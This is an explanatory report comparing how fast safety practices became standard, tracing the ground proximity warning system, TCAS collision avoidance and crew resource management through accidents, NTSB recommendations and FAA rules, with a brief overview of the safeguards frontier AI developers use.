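# How fast safety practices became standard in aviation, the process industries and AI

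## How to time the spread of a safety practice

A safety practice is a device, method, training course or management system that people use to prevent accidents or limit their harm. Most practices start with one engineer, one airline or one chemical plant and reach the rest of the industry over some years, and some eventually become legal requirements.

Commercial aviation and the process industries (chemical plants, refineries and similar plants that process materials in bulk) have good records of how four safety practices spread. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Crew resource management, or CRM, trains flight crews in communication, leadership and decision-making. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team uses a fixed set of guide words to review a plant's design for dangerous deviations.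 Process safety management, or PSM, is a set of linked duties for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. All four now have some place in US law. Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models have been adopting safety practices of their own, and aviation is an obvious comparison for judging their speed. How fast they look by that comparison depends a good deal on what one measures.

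### Five dates

Five dates describe the course of a practice well enough to compare it with another:

1. First workable form: someone has a version that does the job, if only in a prototype or a trial.
2. First regular use: an operator relies on it in ordinary service.
3. Published industry guide: a manual, standard or circular lets an outsider adopt the practice without going to its inventor.
4. Legal requirement: a regulator issues a final rule, or a legislature passes a statute, that obliges operators to use it.
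5. Compliance deadline: the last day on which an operator may lawfully work without it.

A legal requirement that comes with a deadline is a mandate.

Treating these dates as the same can misdate the spread of a practice in either direction. The date of a legal requirement is too late if the practice was already common, and too early if most operators did not yet follow it. The five dates also don't always fall in the order listed, since regulators sometimes write the rule before the technical guide.

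### An example: the ground proximity warning system

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) is designed to prevent crashes in which a crew in full control of a sound aircraft unknowingly flies it into the ground. The early version used a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, and raised an alarm when, for instance, the aircraft was descending too fast for its height.

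On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 descending through cloud toward Washington Dulles airport, hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Later that month, the United States required ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) on large airliners. Many people read this as cause and effect. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, counts the mandate among the most significant outcomes of the investigation.

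The dates do not allow that. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set them out in the rule itself, the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*. It had proposed the requirement on September 12, 1974, eleven weeks before the crash. It issued the final version on December 18, published it on December 24 and made it effective on January 23, 1975, with a compliance deadline of December 1, 1975. Congress was on the subject before the crash as well: the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Oversight of FAA, ground proximity warning system* (1974) is the record of a hearing on September 18. And the investigation was nowhere near finished. Its report, the NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), dates from November 26, 1975, eleven months after the rule. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board,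 the independent body that investigates US air accidents.)

The crash of Flight 514 may have sped up the rule. The FAA issued the final version only 17 days after the accident and gave airlines less time to comply than it had proposed. But the agency attributed the shorter period to public comments and its own further inquiries, and when it explained why the device was needed, it cited "recent air carrier accidents" without naming the flight.

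So the end point is firm, at least to within a few weeks. The starting point is not. Aviation Week's *C. Donald Bateman* has Bateman, the engineer behind the device, pioneering the first system in 1969. Honeywell (2014), the company that later employed him, puts the start of his work in the late 1960s, which fits. Yet another page from Honeywell, a list of its safety innovations, has its engineers developing the first GPWS in 1975. Here is how long the United States took to require the device, depending on where the clock starts:

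| Starting point | Date | Time until the rule of December 18, 1974 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First system, according to Aviation Week | 1969 | 5 to 6 years |
| NTSB first asks for such a device | November 10, 1971 | 3 years and 1 month |
| FAA proposes the rule | September 12, 1974 | 14 weeks |
| Crash of TWA Flight 514 | December 1, 1974 | 17 days |
| First system, according to Honeywell's list | 1975 | The rule comes first |

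Someone could use real dates from the table to argue either that regulators are slow (the top row) or that they act within days of a disaster (the fourth row).

For most purposes first regular use is the best place to start, since a prototype can sit in a laboratory for a long time without protecting anyone. It is also often the worst documented of the five. Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, writes that airlines were fitting GPWS voluntarily before the mandate, and connects this with the loss of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 in the Everglades in December 1972 and other crashes like it. Honeywell names Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) and Pan Am among the first customers but gives no year. *System monitors terrain closure* (1974), a short trade article, reported that the DC-10s SAS would put into service in 1975 would carry the system and that Douglas, the manufacturer, would offer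 it as standard equipment on that type. These sources don't date first regular use more exactly than the early 1970s.

The FAA required ground proximity warning systems sooner than many airlines could install them. Aviation Week (1975) reported at the end of March that two makers had each sold close to 1,200 systems and that Eastern was one of the last major carriers to choose a supplier. But by the autumn the Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, was petitioning for more time because its members expected to have the required equipment on only 78.5% of their combined fleets by the deadline. That figure deserves some suspicion because it came from a trade body arguing for a delay, but the FAA's own review found that many operators could not comply for reasons beyond their control. In an amendment of October 28, 1975, also titled *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, the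 FAA allowed individual extensions to June 1, 1976. According to the FAA chronology reproduced in *This Day in FAA History*, all the major airlines complied by the end of 1976, two years after the rule, and a further rule in 1978 extended the requirement to smaller commuter jets.

The date of the published guide is out of sequence. A library catalog dates the FAA's *AC 25-6*, an advisory circular on the system, to 1974, the year of the rule, but the NTSB was still calling it a proposed circular in February 1975. The FAA added the binding technical standard to the rule in May 1975, five months after requiring the device. One commenter objected that the change penalized operators who had installed the system "in advance of a regulatory requirement", because equipment that did not meet the new standard would have to be modified or removed by January 1977. The FAA did not accept the objection.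 Early adopters of any safety practice run this risk when the standard comes after the product.

### Who does what

Several kinds of organization turn up in every case, and it is easy to credit one with another's work.

A regulator writes binding rules and can punish those who break them. Three US regulators matter here. The FAA covers aviation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, which in a chemical plant means the people on the site, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for the public and the environment outside it. Congress has authority over all three, and can pass a requirement itself or order a regulator to write one. In a 1987 statute, which Young mentions in the next article of his series, Congress ordered the FAA to write a regulation requiring TCAS on airliners.

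The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make an airline install anything or make the FAA require it. The history of the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) before 1974 is an example. In November 1971 the NTSB recommended developing a ground proximity warning device for the approach and landing. The FAA replied that existing instruments and procedures were "safe and adequate", on the assumption that crews kept proper cockpit discipline. In February 1972 the NTSB asked the FAA to require the device on all airliners and got the same answer. It tried again that April, in a report arguing that in several crashes of the type the device was meant to prevent, something unusual had distracted the crew, discipline had broken down, and nobody was watching the altimeter. The report argued that a warning would have brought their attention back.

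The FAA gave way in 1974, 37 months after the NTSB's first request, though its opinion had changed little. In the 1974 rule it still held that the existing instruments were adequate as long as crews followed procedure. But it added that airliners had kept hitting the ground anyway, and that a warning might have prevented some of those crashes.

After the rule, the NTSB continued to recommend changes and the FAA continued to decide whether to require them. In a letter of February 3, the NTSB (1975) welcomed the requirement and asked for an additional alarm for aircraft that sink below the electronic glidepath that guides them to the runway. More than half of the major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened during the approach. The NTSB wanted the alarm by December 1, 1975. The FAA required it, but set the deadline six months later.

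Standards bodies are committees, usually of engineers from manufacturers, operators and government, that agree on and publish ways to build or do something. Their standards are voluntary until a regulator writes one into a rule or a customer writes one into a contract. Regulators can also write standards themselves, as the FAA did for GPWS. Industry associations speak for the companies, and they may write guides, survey their members, or lobby for or against a rule. The Air Transport Association's 1975 petition is typical of such lobbying, including its argument that grounding unequipped aircraft would hurt the public as well as the airlines.

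Insurers have no legal authority over safety, but they can refuse to cover a plant or an airline, charge it more, or make a safety practice a condition of the policy. Where an operator cannot work without insurance, that condition may be as binding as a regulation. The FAA's explanation of the GPWS rule does not mention insurers.

### Frontier AI models and their safeguards

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It is a large neural network, trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, that can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A model carrying out such tasks is called an agent. The companies that train frontier models, called frontier developers, now use five main kinds of safeguard. They test a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into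 computer systems or at helping someone make a biological weapon. They filter requests and answers to block misuse. They protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters. They monitor what users and agents do with the model once it is running. They contain agents by running them in closed computer environments with limited access to the internet and other machines. Many developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards.

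### What would show that something drove the change

Accidents, regulators and insurers are the usual explanations for why a safety practice spreads from a few operators to all of them. Each can seem plausible in hindsight, so it helps to decide beforehand what kind of record would support it.

An accident counts as a trigger accident if it happened before the requirement was proposed and officials named it as a reason for requiring the practice, whether in the rule, the statute or the proceedings that led to it. Flight 514 meets neither condition, though later writers often connect it with GPWS. The series of earlier crashes qualifies, because the FAA cited such accidents in 1974, and FAA (1998) credited the rule to studies of them and to the NTSB's recommendations. This test will sometimes miss a crash that frightened officials who never named it, but attributing every rule to the nearest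 disaster seems worse to me.

It can be hard to tell whether a regulator's rule caused a practice to spread or followed its spread. If nearly every operator had adopted the practice before the regulator proposed it, the rule mostly ratified the change. A rise in adoption between the proposal and the deadline, or requests from operators for more time, would be evidence that the rule caused the spread. There is some evidence of both for GPWS. A number of airlines installed it without being required to, but the Air Transport Association needed an extension because not all of its members had done so.

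Crediting insurers with the spread of a practice also requires either a document dated before the legal requirement (a policy condition, a schedule of premiums or an underwriter's inspection standard) or testimony from operators that they adopted the practice to get or keep their cover. Insurers may have had good reason to want a practice, but that does not show that they asked for it.

More than one of these can be at work in the same case, and an accident often has its effect by prompting a regulator to act. It is also possible that none was decisive. The FAA's rule did not bind SAS, a foreign airline, but SAS ordered the warning system anyway, and Douglas was ready to sell it as standard equipment.

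## Airborne collision avoidance, 1956 to 1993

On June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. According to Young, clouds had shortened the time in which either crew could have seen the other airplane, and both crews were busy showing their passengers the view. Controllers could not have helped much. In 1955 only 2 of the country's 20 en route control centers had radar, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989). Most airliners flew under visual rules, which made pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding each other.

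### The search for a device, 1956 to 1981

Working through the Air Transport Association, the airlines began looking for a collision avoidance system in the 1950s and stepped up the search after the 1956 Grand Canyon collision. They wanted a backup that did not depend on ground control, and some protection in airspace that ground control did not cover. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced this effort in *FAA's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*.

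For fifteen years the FAA followed and supported this work without developing or testing any equipment itself. That changed in 1971, after congressional hearings on aircraft collisions. The agency then tested three industry systems, from 1971 to 1975 according to OTA and from 1972 to 1976 according to GAO. They gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic. Each also worked only between aircraft that carried the same equipment. No aircraft carried any yet, so the first airline to buy a set would have gained almost nothing. The FAA concluded that only a federal mandate that also covered private aircraft would make the systems useful.

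The solution relied on transponders, which more than 100,000 aircraft, about 65% of the fleet, then carried. A transponder is a small radio set that answers a radar signal from the ground with an identity code and, in better versions, the aircraft's altitude. Engineers first demonstrated a collision avoidance system based on transponder replies in 1974, and in 1976 the FAA, with the airlines' support, chose to develop this Beacon Collision Avoidance System, or BCAS. An airline that bought it would be protected from most other aircraft from the first day.

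BCAS used the same two frequencies as ground radar, so its signals could interfere with air traffic control. It also made every transponder in range answer at once. Harman, an engineer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory who had worked on the system since 1975, described the effect in *TCAS* (1989). In a crowded area such as Los Angeles, the reply from an aircraft five nautical miles away would overlap with 11 other replies on average, and the receiver could untangle one or two. Installing coordinating equipment on the ground was the obvious fix, but it was expensive. The FAA first planned to keep BCAS out of the busiest areas and build a separate ground-based system for them. In 1980 it gave up the ground-based system and decided that the airborne one would have to work everywhere.

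In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, announced that the agency would concentrate on an improved BCAS, called TCAS. It was to work in dense traffic, need no ground equipment, be compatible with the existing air traffic control system and come in several versions for different kinds of aircraft.

Two techniques did much to make TCAS work in dense traffic. In the first, which engineers called whisper-shout, a TCAS unit sends a quick series of interrogations that rise from low to full power. Each carries an extra pulse that keeps transponders that have already answered from replying again, so the replies arrive a few at a time. The first design had four power levels and the later one had 24. In the second technique, which limits interference, each unit measures how crowded the radio band is and cuts its output when necessary. That shortens its range, but aircraft near big airports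 fly more slowly, so there is still enough warning time.

### How TCAS works

About once a second, a TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, reads its altitude from the code in the reply, and estimates its bearing roughly with a direction-finding antenna. The bearing only helps the crew spot the other aircraft; the alarms do not depend on it.

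The alarms depend on time. The computer divides the range by the speed at which the range is shrinking:

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

Two airliners approaching head-on at 300 knots each close at 600 knots, or one nautical mile every six seconds. When they are about 6.7 miles apart, 40 seconds from meeting, TCAS gives each crew a traffic advisory, which shows where the other aircraft is so the pilots can look for it. At about 4.2 miles, with 25 seconds left, each crew gets a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. According to Harman, 25 seconds is roughly how long it takes for the pilot to react, the airplane to start climbing and the climb to open up a safe gap. The threshold is shorter near the ground and longer at high altitude. TCAS applies a similar test to altitude, so aircraft passing well above or below do not set off the alarm.

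An alarm set at a fixed distance would give different amounts of warning at different closing speeds. When a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 and a Cessna 172 collided over San Diego on September 25, 1978, killing 144 people, they were closing at only 75 knots. At that speed, an alarm set for 4.2 miles would sound more than three minutes before the collision, while one set for 25 seconds would sound at about half a mile. Because half a mile is so close, and because aircraft speed up and measurements are never perfect, the designers also extended the alarm boundary by a small margin, most commonly 0.3 miles.

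If both aircraft have TCAS II, the version for airliners, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. What the crew gets in other cases depends on what the other aircraft carries:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What a TCAS II crew receives |
| --- | --- |
| No transponder | Nothing |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisory only |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Traffic advisory, then an order to climb or descend |
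| TCAS II | Both advisories, with the two aircraft's orders coordinated |

Harman cites a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft would have a transponder in 92% of an airliner's close encounters, but would report its altitude in only 61%. So in about four in ten encounters, TCAS could not have told the crew whether to climb or descend.

The smaller TCAS I, meant for commuter aircraft, gives traffic advisories but no instructions to maneuver. A planned TCAS III would have added instructions to turn left or right.

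### What the airline trials found

After the San Diego collision, the FAA asked whether TCAS would have worked there. The airliner had been descending onto a small aircraft climbing beneath it, and each fuselage would have blocked some of the radio signal. The FAA put an experimental TCAS unit in a Boeing 727, leased a Cessna 172 and flew the encounter repeatedly near Boston. TCAS tracked the Cessna every time, and in the run that Harman shows, it did so for more than two minutes before the closest approach. The tests are good evidence about the radio link, but they cannot show how the San Diego crew would have responded to a warning.

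The airline trials tested the device in ordinary service. Piedmont Airlines carried early units on two Boeing 727s from November 1981, recording data for about 900 flight hours, but the crews had no display. In a second Piedmont trial, from March 1987 to January 1988, the pilots of one 727 could see the advisories but could act on them only in clear weather. The crews liked the help in finding other traffic, but the alerts came more often than engineers had expected.

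United Airlines then flew two aircraft with near-production TCAS units, certified for the full range of airline operations, from January to July 1988. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the rule that made TCAS mandatory, reports 933 traffic advisories and 68 resolution advisories, which are orders to climb or descend, in 2,066 flight hours. That is one traffic advisory every 2.2 hours and one order about every 30 hours, or two orders a month for a pilot flying 60 hours a month. Large transports had been in only two midair collisions in US airspace in the previous 15 years, so nearly all of the encounters that triggered these orders would have ended safely anyway. United still judged TCAS highly desirable for routine operations, provided that its logic was changed to eliminate disruptive and unnecessary advisories.

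Engineers made two rounds of changes. They had identified the first, known as Change 6, before United's flights began. If TCAS had told a crew to climb and the other aircraft then also changed course, the existing software displayed a message that the advisory was invalid and gave the crew no further guidance. Change 6 removed that message and let the computer calculate another maneuver. It also made TCAS less likely to tell a crew to cross through the other aircraft's altitude. The trials led to Change 7, meant mainly to reduce alerts on approach to an airport and in areas with many aircraft that did not report altitude. The FAA required only Change 6, which it considered sufficient for safety.

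Whether pilots should have to obey every TCAS order was harder to settle by testing. The Air Transport Association at first wanted them to obey without exception. Pilots wanted discretion, and the trials gave them an argument for it. A controller might already have told a climbing aircraft to level off below the crew's own, and a crew that had heard this on the radio would know that the TCAS order was unnecessary. The standards in force by 1989 allowed this discretion, requiring a crew to follow the order unless it had other information, such as a sighting of the other aircraft.

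### Cerritos and the law

On August 31, 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 and a small private Piper collided over Cerritos, California. Until then the FAA had left it to manufacturers and airlines to bring TCAS into service. On September 19, FAA administrator Donald Engen told reporters that the agency would require the system on large airliners. "We're going to force the issue," he said, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*. Another FAA official complained anonymously that private industry had made no move to develop and sell a product. The airlines' spokesman replied that they too had been disappointed by the delay.

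The best evidence that the Cerritos collision triggered the change in policy is the newspaper's report that it was part of the FAA's motive. This is a reporter's summary of what officials said, not a statement in a legal document. The law Congress passed the following year cites the number of near collisions, and the FAA's explanation of its final rule does not mention Cerritos. Still, the timing fits, and the record contains no other event that would explain such an abrupt change.

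After Cerritos, buying TCAS II was no longer voluntary, but the collision did not obviously speed up the engineering. The FAA had once planned to have the system available nationwide by mid-1985, and trials with airlines were already in preparation by the time of the accident. TCAS might not have prevented this collision, because the Piper had a transponder but could not report its altitude. The DC-9's crew would have received a traffic advisory but no instruction to climb or descend.

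Some pilots wanted to wait for TCAS III because they considered a turn safer than a climb or descent. Engen replied in Time magazine, "let's get a TCAS II in operation, and let's get on with it". TCAS III was still years from being ready, so waiting would have delayed the use of a device that already worked.

The FAA issued its proposal on August 21, 1987, with a deadline for large airliners three years after the final rule. The public had until December 24 to comment. On December 30, the President signed Public Law 100-223, the Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act of 1987. It gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS II and the airlines 30 more months to install it on every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, making the installation deadline December 30, 1991. The FAA told Congress that it was extremely difficult to complete certification in 18 months because each manufacturer's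 design needed separate approval for each type of aircraft. It decided that meeting the overall 48-month limit would satisfy the law.

The statute also settled whether TCAS was worth the money, which would otherwise have been a closer question. A 1981 presidential order barred agencies from regulating unless the benefits outweighed the costs, so far as the law allowed. The FAA estimated that TCAS would cost the large airlines $563 million over 15 years. It expected two to seven midair collisions involving large aircraft in that time without the rule, and valued avoiding them at $207 million to $724 million. On those figures, the benefits exceeded the cost only if at least six collisions would otherwise have occurred. The FAA had other arguments, including the damage a major collision does to public confidence in flying. It also wrote that the calculation was not meant to justify the rule,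 because Congress had already done so.

The FAA issued the final rule on January 5, 1989. It required TCAS II on aircraft with more than 30 seats by December 30, 1991. It also required TCAS I, which nobody had built at the time, on turbine-powered aircraft with 10 to 30 seats by February 9, 1995.

### The objections and the move to 1993

Seventy people and organizations commented on the proposal. The FAA grouped them by interest, from airlines to airframe makers, with no category for insurers. Thirty-three favored requiring TCAS, but about half of those had doubts about the timetable. Twelve commenters asked for between four and seven years, most often five. One state government representative wanted the equipment installed as soon as possible, and three commenters, two of them manufacturers, thought the proposed date was achievable.

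The FAA replied that it could not write a rule contrary to the statute, so it would not consider longer compliance periods for large aircraft. The law left it free to change the requirements for smaller aircraft, and it dropped TCAS II for those with 20 to 30 seats, requiring the simpler TCAS I instead and allowing six years instead of five. Many commenters also wanted the FAA to wait for the results of United's trial, but the agency answered that any fundamental problem would have shown up early.

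Most commenters from outside the United States objected that the country was acting alone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets common standards for air travel, had not yet agreed on how a collision avoidance device should work, and foreign airlines feared buying equipment that would later fail the international standard. The FAA replied that the law made no exception for foreign carriers. It pointed to its engineers' work on the ICAO panel and expected the standard to apply from late 1990, about a year before the deadline. The United States therefore required the device before the international standard was in place, and foreign airlines had to rely on the two standards matching.

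The most hostile comment came from James Pope, who backed a rival system that did not use transponders. He claimed that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the FAA developed TCAS. The FAA answered that GAO had twice investigated his allegations and found them baseless. For comparison, GAO counted 777 deaths in all US midair collisions from 1975 through 1986, and 290 of those 329 collisions involved only private and other small noncommercial aircraft. A cockpit device could have saved most of the people Pope counted only if owners of small aircraft had bought it too.

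The original timetable was not kept. Before the FAA published the rule, a Senate subcommittee doubted that the industry could meet the deadline and asked OTA to investigate. OTA reported in February 1989 that TCAS II was ready to be made mandatory, but that equipping the whole fleet at once was risky because airlines could finish the work and then learn of a fault that meant modifying every set. It recommended equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet first and observing how pilots, controllers and TCAS interacted.

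In December 1989 Congress allowed the FAA to extend the deadline by up to two years and ordered a one-year in-service evaluation, under *Public Law 101-236* (1989). The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) required airlines with more than 30 covered aircraft to equip 20% of them by the end of 1990. All US airlines had to reach 50% by the end of 1991 and 100% by December 30, 1993. (Young attributes the 1993 deadline to the 1987 law, but it came from the extension.) The FAA argued that the slower schedule was safer because mechanics would not have to neglect other critical work to install TCAS in time.

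Foreign airlines told the FAA that they did not reserve particular aircraft for American routes, so a rule covering 20% of their fleet would in practice cover all of it. The FAA agreed and dropped the intermediate steps for them, but said it had no power to move the 1993 date. Smaller US airlines asked the FAA to exempt any carrier with fewer than 50 aircraft from those steps. The FAA refused because an exemption would have given them an advantage over competitors who complied, but it allowed waivers where installation was impracticable.

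On the five dates, TCAS looks like this:

| Date | TCAS II |
| --- | --- |
| First workable form | 1974 (BCAS), though not for dense traffic |
| First regular use | 1987 and 1988 in the airline trials; larger fleets from 1990 |
| Published industry guide | September 1983 (performance standards); October 1988 (FAA advisory circular) |
| Legal requirement | December 30, 1987 (statute); January 1989 (rule) |
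| Compliance deadline | December 30, 1991, later December 30, 1993 |

Harman gives two reasons why TCAS took so long. Pilots, controllers, airlines and manufacturers all had to support the system, and the danger seemed to recede. After the San Diego collision, many people feared that collisions were becoming more frequent. If they had been right, the government might have turned to TCAS years earlier. Instead, the collision rate fell, and the engineers used the time to refine the design.

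### Extensions, Überlingen and the effect on risk

At the end of 1994, the FAA also delayed the TCAS I deadline for smaller aircraft, from February 9 to December 31, 1995. The Regional Airline Association, which represented commuter airlines, had reminded the agency that it had postponed the TCAS II deadline after many objections (FAA, 1994). The FAA had first proposed March 1997 but chose an earlier date out of concern for safety. Lopez reported that a manufacturer's late delivery of test equipment had contributed to the delay.

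The 1989 rule did not cover cargo aircraft unless they also carried passengers, although freighters can collide with airliners too. Congress later required cargo aircraft above 15,000 kilograms to carry equipment at least as protective as TCAS II. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44716*, a summary of the statute, gives the deadline as December 31, 2002, with a possible two-year extension. In Europe, the program that coordinated air traffic control adopted a policy of mandatory collision avoidance in 1995.

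By 2002, a crew could often expect the other aircraft to have TCAS as well. On July 1 of that year, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Both aircraft had TCAS, and both crews had received warnings. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. TCAS coordinates its instructions to move the two aircraft apart, so a crew that does the opposite may go the same way as the other aircraft. Since the accident, the rule has been that pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if the controller contradicts it. The Air Transport Association had asked for a similar rule at the start, but the trials left the question open, and it was settled only after the accident.

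It is hard to say how much TCAS has reduced the risk of collision, because the most readily available figures are projections from before anyone had to install it. GAO reports two studies that the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, did for the FAA. The first, from 1983, put the risk of a near midair collision at 1 in 100,000 flight hours. It projected that TCAS II would cut the risk by 58%, to 1 in 236,000, or by about 95%, to 1 in 1,900,000, if all other aircraft reported their altitude. GAO did not check the studies or their assumptions. The larger cut depended on the transponders in other aircraft, which is why the 1987 law also ordered the FAA to extend the requirement for altitude reporting.

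Comparing collisions before and after 1993 would not isolate the mandate's effect either, because there were too few collisions, the rate was already falling, and the altitude-reporting rule took effect over the same years. The FAA said in 1989 that it could not separate the effects of its two rules. Young writes that some estimates of lives saved run into the thousands but that the number is difficult to establish. The resolution advisories issued in service suggest that the device is useful fairly often, but the Überlingen collision shows that it cannot prevent collisions on its own.

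### The Washington collision and ACAS X

On January 29, 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route dangerously close to a runway approach and had not acted on years of data about close calls there. It also found that neither aircraft had adequate equipment to alert its crew to the other, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The NTSB made about 50 recommendations.

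ACAS X is the successor to TCAS II, and its version for airliners is called ACAS Xa. Like TCAS, ACAS Xa withholds its advisories below certain heights, because an airplane about to land has little room to descend and alarms can distract its crew. In 1988, United's trial persuaded engineers to reduce alerts during approach. The collision in Washington happened during that part of a flight. The question for the FAA is whether the new system can give useful warnings closer to the ground without bringing back the nuisance alarms.

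Congress has two bills on this. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously on December 17, 2025. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B (ADS-B Out), and the bill's main provision would require them to receive and display other aircraft's broadcasts as well (ADS-B In). The House voted on the bill on February 24, 2026, under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell short. House leaders turned to their own bill, the ALERT Act, according to AIN's *Eyes Turn to Alert Act after Rotor Act Fails* (2026).

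Both bills have a section on ACAS X (Davis, 2026, *Side-by-Side Comparison of Aviation Safety Bills*). According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*, the House version would require the FAA to evaluate whether it is feasible to lower the heights at which ACAS Xa stops giving advisories. It would not require anyone to install anything.

The NTSB objected to the ALERT Act as introduced, mainly because of ADS-B In. The bill required only turbine-powered civil aircraft to carry equipment capable of receiving ADS-B broadcasts, while the Board wanted working receivers on all aircraft in the airspace concerned. The NTSB (2026) told the two responsible House committees in a letter of February 26 that the bill would not carry out many of the Board's recommendations. The Board had asked for ADS-B In before, as it had for ground proximity warnings. NTSB staff pointed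 out that the Board's finding on the probable cause of the Washington collision includes the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, "including ADS-B In".

The House passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 on April 15, 2026, according to AEA's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*. By then, each chamber had passed its own bill, and the two had to agree on one before the FAA would be legally required to act on either ADS-B In or ACAS X.

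## Crew resource management training, 1979 to 1998

The FAA took sixteen years to go from urging airlines to teach crew resource management (CRM) to requiring it. CRM is harder to inspect than equipment such as TCAS, which an inspector can see in the cockpit. An inspector can confirm that a pilot attended the course, but it is harder to check whether that pilot will speak up three years later when the captain is making a mistake. The difficulty of measuring what the course achieves affected what the rule finally said.

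### United Flight 173

On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, in good weather. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a thump and a yaw to the right, and the lights confirming that the main gear had locked did not come on. Corrosion had broken a part on the right side, so the gear there had dropped instead of extending slowly, which disabled a switch. The gear was down and locked, as mechanical indicators on the wings showed, and United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence.

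Instead the aircraft circled for about an hour while the pilots discussed the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an evacuation. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when it began to circle and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so the fuel would last roughly an hour.

The other two men in the cockpit mentioned the fuel several times. At about 5:50 p.m., with some 5,000 pounds of fuel left, the captain asked for landing figures that assumed another 15 minutes in the air and 3,000 or 4,000 pounds remaining. "Not enough," the flight engineer said, adding that 15 minutes would run them low. The captain kept to his plan and later sent the flight engineer to the cabin to check on the preparations. When the first officer said they were losing an engine, the captain asked why twice before he got the answer,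 "Fuel." The aircraft crashed in a Portland suburb at about 6:15, six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel. It said the other two flight crew members contributed by either not grasping how critical the fuel situation was or not getting their concern across to him. The first officer had made only subtle comments until the first engine stopped. The Board called the accident an example of a recurring problem in cockpit management and teamwork, and wanted assertiveness training in the standard curriculum for all airline cockpit and cabin crews.

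The NTSB's formal recommendation asked for much less than that. Recommendation A-79-47, reproduced in the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, called for a bulletin directing FAA inspectors to "urge" their airlines to teach flight deck resource management, especially participative management for captains and assertiveness for the other cockpit crew. The FAA replied on August 22, 1979, that it was preparing the bulletin, and issued it in November. The NTSB closed the matter as acceptably resolved in March 1980.

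A companion recommendation, A-79-66, asked the FAA to give inspectors criteria for judging the scope, quality and effectiveness of such training. The NTSB also closed that recommendation, in January 1980, based on a bulletin that emphasized the training's benefits. Eighteen years later, GAO found that inspectors still had no such criteria for most airlines' ordinary training programs.

### What the training teaches

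NASA's Ames Research Center had been working on cockpit teamwork since the later 1970s, and in 1979 it held a workshop for airlines and government agencies. Research presented there traced the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership, according to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. The workshop gave the training its original name, "cockpit resource management", and many of the airlines that attended committed to developing courses.

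The resources in crew resource management (CRM) are the aircraft's systems, the manuals and charts, and the people, including those outside the cockpit such as air traffic controllers. According to NASA's *Airline Crew Training*, crews learn to set priorities, share the workload, avoid distractions and talk to each other clearly, and captains learn to lead firmly while still inviting criticism from their juniors. On Flight 173, apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear. A crew trained in CRM would be expected to assign that job early.

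The FAA described three components of a course in *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995), the rule that eventually made CRM compulsory:

1. An initial course introduces the ideas through lectures, discussions, films and exercises. In the programs that the FAA considered most effective, it took about 12 hours for pilots and 8 for flight attendants.
2. The crew practices and gets feedback, preferably in a simulator. In line-oriented flight training (LOFT), a full crew flies a complete trip in real time, and an instructor introduces an emergency that they can handle only by working together. A camera records the session, and the crew then watches and criticizes its own performance. An airline without a simulator can act out scenarios and record those.
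3. Refresher training, usually every year, keeps the subject alive for as long as the person works for the airline. The effective programs spent about 4 hours on it for pilots.

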